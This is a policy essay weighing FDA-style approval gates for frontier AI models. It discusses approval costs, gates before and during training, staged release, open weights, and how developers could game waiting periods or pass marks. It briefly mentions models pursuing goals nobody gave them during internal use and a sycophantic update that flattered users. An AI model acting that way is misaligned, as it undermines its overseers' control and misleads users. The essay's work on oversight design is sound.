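*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, argues that slow approval can kill. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving it and similar drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when an approved product does harm, but seldom when people die waiting for one, so they tend to be too cautious.

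The bias is real, but delaying a successor model usually does less harm than delaying a new kind of drug, because the old model stays available. Users miss only the new model's improvements, and only for as long as the delay lasts. That loss could still be large if the new model is much better at finding software flaws or diagnosing diseases.

A simple calculation shows how the costs compare. Suppose that 100 models apply for approval and 5 are too dangerous to release. The tests catch 3 of the 5, but they also wrongly block 10 of the 95 acceptable ones. Every review takes a month, and the wrongly blocked models lose three more months:

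- Benefits lost during review: 95 × 1 = 95 months
- Extra benefits lost by the blocked models: 10 × 3 = 30 months
- Cost for each dangerous model stopped: 125 ÷ 3 ≈ 42 months

Requiring outside approval is worthwhile if one dangerous release would do more harm than a typical upgrade does good in 42 months. The harm from a model that helps with a deadly pathogen would easily exceed that, but the harm from one that habitually flatters users might not. In this example, most of the lost benefit comes from delaying every acceptable model, so speeding up the review would help more than reducing false alarms.

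The same delay could leave cybersecurity defenders without tools they need to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A regulator could let them have the model early, which the essay supports, but that would be difficult under a rule that treated release as all or nothing.

The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Trump called off a planned signing of the testing order in May because he worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over China, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). *Certified Safe* also calls the effect on America's lead a deep challenge. But a wait before release doesn't have to slow research, and the proposal's security rules would make American models harder to steal.

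Stricter rules can also spread. Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests encouraging stricter AI rules abroad by exporting advanced chips only to countries with a certified system of AI regulation, but expects that building such institutions could take decades. In the meantime, an American approval requirement could keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until a foreign developer built a model with the same ability and published its weights.

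The essay also objects that approval would be a *prior restraint*, the American legal term for blocking speech before publication. The seriousness of this objection depends on what the regulator judges. Testing whether a model can break into a network is much like testing any other dangerous tool. But *Certified Safe* would also set requirements on bias and misinformation, so officials would judge the content of a model's answers. An approval requirement limited to a few dangerous abilities would be easier to defend.

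Opponents are right that no test can prove a model safe, but the FDA doesn't require such proof for drugs, and it approves many with known side effects. A regulator could ask for evidence that a specific kind of failure happens less often than a set limit. Carpenter and Ezell argue that officials should not impose the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine a catastrophe.

A government that rejects formal approval may still control releases informally. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval but argues that the government's use of export controls against Claude Fable was in some ways worse. The model returned with tighter safeguards, but officials never published what had made it too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Under a law passed by Congress, the regulator would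 have to give reasons, and the company could appeal.

### Is release too late?

A check at release can't prevent harm that happens earlier. According to METR, before a model is released, someone could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody gave it while working inside the company. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but not enough. A developer can end public access or internal use, but a trained model's weights can still be stolen.

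The Hugging Face incident in 2026 supports part of this argument, because it happened during a test and a rule about public release would not have prevented it. Unlike a drug that fails its trials, which can sit harmlessly on a shelf, a powerful model that a regulator refuses to approve is still useful to the company that made it and to anyone who steals it.

Requiring approval before training would let a regulator demand better security before there was a model to steal. Belfield proposes that developers first submit a safety case for the training run, and that regulators might later have to approve each run. Very large runs need huge data centres, so they are hard to hide. Governments could also allow only companies that comply with these requirements to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

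This gate's weakness is that it relies on forecasts, because the model doesn't exist yet. *Certified Safe* would have the developer predict the model's scores at several points in training, with a margin of error for each. Overestimating the model's ability would mean paying for unnecessary security, while underestimating it could lead the regulator to pause the run. The developer would therefore have a good reason to be accurate, but it still couldn't forecast an ability that nobody expects.

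A gate during training catches some of these surprises, because the regulator sees test results from each checkpoint. If a model matched the best existing ones after only a third of its training, officials could pause the run until security improved. Tests for dangerous abilities would matter more at this stage than tests of public safeguards, which the developer may not have built yet.

Neither gate would stop a company from secretly copying an unapproved model and using it internally. *Certified Safe* rates this as another deep challenge and suggests protecting employees who report it. In the Volkswagen case, an employee defied supervisors and told regulators about the devices.

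### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and expands access as evidence accumulates. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected technology companies because it could find and exploit software flaws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*. This gives defenders early access and lets the developer see how the model behaves in real work.

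The size of each step determines how much harm could occur before anyone notices a problem. Suppose that the first group has n conversations without a severe failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many conversations, the expected number of failures is at most about:

(3 ÷ n) × 10n = 30

If the developer only doubles the number of conversations, the limit is 6, whatever the size of the first group. Going from 100,000 conversations to a billion takes 4 stages if each is ten times larger than the last, or 14 if each is twice as large. At a week per stage, 14 stages would take 98 days, and a successor might be ready before then.

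This works only for failures that society can tolerate a few times. Testers have to look for failures that would be catastrophic the first time, such as helping someone make a dangerous pathogen, before any release. The calculation also assumes that each new group will use the model the way the previous group did. Trusted companies are unlikely to attack the safeguards, so their clean record is little evidence of what criminals could do. Red-teamers have to test that separately at each stage.

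The developer should state its conditions before the first stage. For example, it could commit to widening access only if the upper bound on severe failures is below a set limit, pausing if a new kind of severe failure appears, and withdrawing the model if a fix doesn't work within a few days. Without such conditions, a company that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away bad results.

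Withdrawing a model is much easier if the previous one is still running. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after the sycophantic update. Keeping old models available takes computing power, but it gives businesses a model to use if the new one is withdrawn. Londoño notes that sudden restrictions on a model can disrupt companies worldwide that rely on it. But a rollback can't undo harm already done, and attackers keep any working exploit the model has written for them.

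Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them on private computers and retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer can't monitor these users, limit their number or take the copies back. It could offer the model through its own service first, which would reveal some faults, but publishing the weights later would still happen all at once and couldn't be undone. Testers therefore have to judge an open model before publication as an attacker could use it, with its filters removed and its safeguards trained away. The same applies to a closed model if someone steals it.

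### A waiting period or a pass mark?

A regulator could hold every new model for a fixed period, such as 90 days, or approve each one once it meets set criteria. A fixed period gives defenders time to fix flaws the model has found, but like the EU's 20-day minimum, it doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time well.

The 90-day wait would also slow developers less than it seems. A company could train its next model during the wait, so new models would come out as often as before, but each 90 days later. Meanwhile, its staff could use the newer model, which would widen the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen. That makes METR's worry about internal deployment more serious.

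The easiest way to game a waiting period is to submit an early checkpoint to start the clock, then keep changing the model until release. A developer could also answer testers' questions slowly until time ran out. The regulator could restart the clock after any important change and stop it while a developer withheld information, but officials would have to judge which changes were important.

Approval criteria give developers a reason to fix problems and prepare evidence early. They also let low-risk models through quickly. However, a developer could train its model on the expected questions, or keep submitting slightly different versions until one passed. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer submits ten versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping the tests private makes it harder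 to train on the questions. To counter repeated submissions, the regulator has to count every attempt and demand stronger evidence after each failure.

A developer could also lobby for an exemption, as Boeing did in 2014 when it persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX. Officials can misuse criteria too, by changing them for a company they dislike or by refusing to accept any evidence as sufficient.

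The best arrangement would probably require the regulator to publish its approval criteria before the final tests and give outside testers a minimum period with the exact version and safeguards meant for release. Officials would then have to approve or refuse the model by a deadline and publish their reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. If they missed the deadline, the developer could go to court for a decision but could not release the model in the meantime. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would frustrate developers less, but it would let the most complicated models through whenever the regulator was short of staff.
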